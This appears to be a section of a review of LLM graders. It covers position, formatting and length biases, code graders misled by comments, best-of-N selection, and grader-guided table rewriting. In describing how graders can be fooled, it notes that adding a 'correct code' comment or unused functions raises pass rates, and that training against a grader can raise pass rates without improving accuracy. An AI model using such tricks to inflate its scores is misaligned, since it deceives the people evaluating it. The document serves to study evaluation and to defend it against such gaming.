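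Graders have more room to differ in strictness on essays than on a recipe they mark PASS or FAIL against a reference, so the shifts may be smaller for structured output. An evaluator can avoid the problem entirely by downloading an open model and keeping the file. For tables, this need not reduce accuracy much, since Gemma-4-31b agreed with Horn and Keuper's raters almost as well as Claude Opus 4.6 did.

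### Order, length and formatting

A grader is biased if it responds to something other than quality, such as the order of the answers in pairwise grading. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) gave each of 21 graders pairs of MT-Bench answers in both orders. An unbiased grader would choose each position half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of that, but Qwen 3 8B chose one position about 69% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Flash about 63%. Qwen and Gemini were also highly consistent from run to run, so a repeatability test alone would have made them look trustworthy.

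Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tested other preferences with pairs in which neither answer was better. In some pairs, one answer used Markdown formatting and the other had the same content in plain prose. In others, one answer was nearly three times as long without being more useful. The score is the share of verdicts for the formatted or longer answer minus the share for the other one, so 0 means no bias:

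| Grader | Formatting | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.72 | +0.24 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| GPT-4o | +0.10 | −0.04 |

People may find Markdown easier to read, so Soumik had two people judge 30 of the formatting pairs. They chose Markdown 57% of the time on average, while every model grader except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of the same pairs.

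Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in any of their 21 graders, including Gemini 2.5 Flash. They measured the correlation between length and verdict on ordinary answers, which also differ in quality. Soumik's pairs are a more direct test because the extra length was the only difference that should have affected the verdict.

Some graders also favour their own outputs. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) lists several earlier studies of this preference, and *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found it in graders that read images, as many graders of document pages do. In Soumik's comparison of answers from Gemini and Claude, graders didn't consistently favour answers from their own model family. Using a grader from a company whose models aren't in the test is still a sensible precaution.

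### What reduces these biases

The usual remedy for order bias is to ask the grader twice with the answers swapped, keep the verdict if both replies agree, and otherwise call a tie. Soumik combined this with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning. Agreement with people on 400 MT-Bench comparisons rose by 11.5 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4 and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The gains for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were not statistically significant.

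Swapping the order of the answers can't remove a preference for formatting, because the formatted answer is still formatted when it comes second. For structured output, it is better to convert both answers to the same notation before grading. If one model writes tables in HTML and another in Markdown, the evaluator can convert the Markdown tables to HTML, although this takes some parsing.

Another option is to use several graders, but they help less than their number suggests. If every pair of graders has a correlation of γ, then N graders are worth about this many independent ones:

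```
N / (1 + (N − 1) × γ)
```

However many graders the evaluator adds, the panel is never equivalent to more than 1/γ independent graders, where γ is the average correlation between graders' scores. *RoPoLL* (2026) measured average correlations of 0.49 on two datasets and 0.71 on another, so even a very large panel would be equivalent to only about 2.0 independent graders on the first two and 1.4 on the third. These estimates may be too low, because scores also correlate when graders recognise real differences in quality.

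### Code that claims to be correct

Moon, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Judge Code by Its Cover*, tested whether superficial features affect graders' verdicts on code. For each of five programming languages, they took one correct and one wrong solution to each of 200 beginner contest problems, 2,000 programs in all. They removed all comments, then made six kinds of change that don't affect what a program does. Six graders saw the task and the program, without a reference or tests, and reasoned step by step before deciding whether the program was correct.

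These were GPT-4o's results on the Python programs:

| Change | Correct programs accepted | Wrong programs rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 84.7% | 63.1% |
| Comment saying "correct code" | 92.2% | 51.0% |
| Comment suggesting an expert author | 84.6% | 60.8% |
| Comment suggesting a beginner | 79.6% | 71.0% |
| Comments describing a different task | 60.5% | 82.5% |
| Random 24-letter variable names | 87.3% | 55.4% |
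| One extra function that never runs | 77.7% | 67.2% |

The comment "correct code" made GPT-4o accept more programs, both correct and incorrect. Misleading descriptions made it accept fewer and were the most damaging change overall. GPT-4o's largest drop in accuracy was on correct Java programs, from 86.5% to 59.8%. Larger models weren't reliably more resistant to these changes.

Overall accuracy can hide these shifts. For GPT-4o on Python, the average of the two columns drops only from 73.9% with no change to 71.5% with misleading comments. But if half of a model's programs were correct, GPT-4o would mark 61% as correct with no comments, 39% if the comments described the wrong task, and 71% if each program had the comment "correct code". A developer could therefore raise the model's score by ten points by training it to add that comment.

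More padding had a stronger effect. Gemini 2.0 Flash rejected 63.5% of the wrong Python programs in their original form but only 46.7% with eight unused functions added.

Moon and colleagues also prompted Gemini to write test cases before deciding. The average shift on wrong programs fell from 8.4 to 4.1 percentage points, but accuracy on the unchanged programs dropped from 71.6% to 66.8%. Deleting comments automatically seems a better remedy, because it would remove four of the six features without changing what the program does. The evaluator can also run the program, which makes the comments irrelevant.

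The graders date from 2024 and early 2025, and the researchers leave open whether a reference would have made them harder to mislead. A current grader with a reference may well do better. An evaluator can easily check by adding "correct code" to some wrong programs and grading them again.

### Choosing the best of several outputs

Developers also use graders to choose between outputs or improve them. They might have a model extract the same table four times and keep the version with the highest score, or send the grader's criticisms back to the model. Both uses require the grader to detect often small differences between attempts at the same task.

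Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, measured how much a grader helps with this choice. GPT-5 scored four answers to each of 5,000 chatbot prompts from 0 to 100. The dataset already had a quality score for each answer, which Landesberg treated as correct. The main measure is recovery:

```
recovery = (quality of the grader's choice − quality of a random choice)
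           / (quality of the best answer − quality of a random choice)
```

Each quality is an average over all prompts. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68. A random choice would average about 0.74. A grader that picks the 0.90 answer has a recovery of 100%, and one that gives all four the same score has a recovery of 0%.

GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the quality scores, but its recovery was only 21.0%. It picked the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Most of the variation in quality was between prompts, since some had four good answers and others had four poor ones. GPT-5's scores reflected this difference, which raised the correlation but doesn't help in choosing among four answers to the same prompt. Among answers to the same prompt, the correlation was only 0.27, and GPT-5 gave tied scores to two thirds of the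 pairs.

Direct comparison did better than scoring each answer separately when there were only two answers. On 7,000 pairs, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9% and recovery rose from 21.1% to 61.2%. The set included 500 easy pairs with a deliberately unhelpful answer, which raised the overall figures. In a small test with four answers, comparing every pair did worse than separate scoring. Recovery fell from 26.2% to 12.3% for GPT-4.1 mini on 100 prompts, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5 on 40. The 61.2% is weak evidence for using pairwise comparison with more than two answers.

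A better grader may matter more. On a sample of 500 prompts, recovery was 69.4% with GPT-5.2 and 18.6% with Llama 3.3 70B. These were chatbot answers, but the same problem could arise with tables. A grader might detect that a simple table is easier to extract than a complicated one, yet fail to identify the best of four attempts at the complicated one.

### Rewriting tables with a grader's feedback

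Kim tested the reliability of a model grader on tables. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite turned a picture of a table into HTML. The same model then compared the HTML with the picture, gave a score from 0 to 100 and listed the errors. It used the list to rewrite the HTML, and repeated the process until there were eight versions, including the original. Kim used 476 tables from FinTabNet, a set of company accounts, and 272 from the more varied OmniDocBench. The model never saw the reference tables, which Kim used only afterwards to compute TEDS.

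On the financial tables, average TEDS fell from 0.792 for the first version to 0.772 for the last. About 42% of the tables got worse and 24% improved. On OmniDocBench, the average rose by only 0.002 because gains on some tables offset losses on others.

Among pairs of versions that differed, the grader gave both the same score 49.1% of the time on the financial tables and 37.5% on OmniDocBench. Even when TEDS differed by at least 0.05, the tie rates were 42.2% and 23.6%. The scores were therefore little help in choosing a version, as the average changes in TEDS show:

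| Version kept | FinTabNet | OmniDocBench |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 0 |
| Last | −0.020 | +0.002 |
| Random | −0.014 | +0.003 |
| Highest score, earliest if tied | −0.006 | +0.007 |
| Highest score, latest if tied | −0.018 | +0.005 |
| New version only if it scores 20 points higher | −0.002 | +0.012 |
| Winner of pairwise comparisons | −0.019 | +0.006 |
| Best by TEDS | +0.019 | +0.026 |

Better versions existed, as the last row shows, but no policy based on the grader's verdicts improved on the first version in both datasets. The 20-point rule came closest, partly because it replaced only 12 of the 476 financial tables. Kim picked that margin after seeing the results, so its gain on OmniDocBench may be partly luck.

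Choosing the earliest of the tied versions gave a recovery, by Landesberg's definition, of 24.5% on FinTabNet and 19.4% on OmniDocBench, close to the 21.0% for chatbot answers. The scores may have contributed little to this result on the financial tables, because early versions were usually better anyway. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 also scored the versions of 75 financial tables, and neither did clearly better than a random pick.

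The grader's advice doesn't seem to have caused the decline. On 99 financial tables, average TEDS fell by 0.012 with the feedback and by the same amount when Gemini was told only to improve the table. In a further test, which started from the same first versions and gave no feedback, telling the model to leave the structure alone unless the picture clearly required a change reduced the share of financial tables that lost more than 0.10 TEDS from 3.6% to 0.8%. Rewriting a mostly correct table was risky in itself, and the grader often failed to detect the damage.

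The result also depends on which model writes the tables. In trials on 100 tables, the process raised average TEDS by 0.09 for Claude Haiku 4.5, whose first versions were poor, and lowered it by 0.06 for Kimi K2.6, whose first versions were the best.

### A weak grader or a weak yardstick?

Kim's graders had no reference, unlike the graders that agreed closely with people in Horn and Keuper's study. This is realistic, since people extract tables they don't already have, but it means the results don't apply to graders used with a reference.

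TEDS is also a questionable measure of which version is better. It agreed only moderately with Horn and Keuper's raters, and it penalises harmless differences in layout. In one of Kim's examples, the first version put a section label in an ordinary cell, as the reference did. The grader's feedback was that this hid the table's hierarchy, so the next version stretched the label across the full width. The TEDS score fell, though many readers would consider the change an improvement or not care.

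Kim reviewed 48 of the grader's complaints and judged that 34 conflicted with the reference. Of these, 28 were about layout conventions, and only four described something that wasn't in the picture. Kim argues that the structure really had changed in such cases, because the layout-only version of TEDS fell too. But that score uses the same reference, so it would also fall after a harmless change of convention.

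Some of the ties may have been correct, because a tie is the right verdict on two versions that differ only in convention. The poor repeatability is harder to explain away, because measuring it doesn't depend on TEDS. When Gemini scored the same versions three times, the same version or versions scored highest in every run for only 41% of tables.

Human judgments would show whether the grader or TEDS was the weak measure. Researchers could take pairs of versions that the two rank differently, along with pairs that the grader tied and TEDS separated. People who work with accounts would see the original picture and, without knowing either score, choose the more useful version or call a tie. If they mostly sided with TEDS, the grader was weak. If they sided with the grader, or saw no difference where TEDS showed a large one, the problem was TEDS. With 300 pairs, the margin of error would be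 about six percentage points.

The same graders should also judge the pairs with the reference in the prompt. If adding the reference made them agree more with TEDS but not with the accountants, they would have learned only its layout conventions.

### Similarity scores as targets

Developers can't use a similarity score to choose between new outputs that have no reference. They can use one in training, where references are available, but a model may then learn to raise the score without improving its outputs. Tran and colleagues showed how weakly BLEU can track quality when they made a system's translated programs worse without changing their BLEU scores. They made these changes deliberately rather than by training a model, so the result doesn't show how often training would exploit the weakness.

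In the recipe example, a perfect copy of the reference has a BLEU score of 1. Output A loses 0.60 for its harmless variations, while output B loses 0.27 for the wrong oven temperature. A model trained on these scores would raise its score more than twice as much by copying the reference's wording as by correcting the temperature.

BLEU has still worked as a training reward for chatbot answers. Chang and colleagues' model, trained with BLEU, performed almost as well as one trained with a reward model. Model graders can also fail as training targets. In a study Kim cites, training against a grader that had no reference answers raised the share of answers it passed, but their accuracy stagnated. Whichever score developers train on, they can use a second test that was not part of training, such as expert ratings of a sample, to check whether the outputs have really improved.
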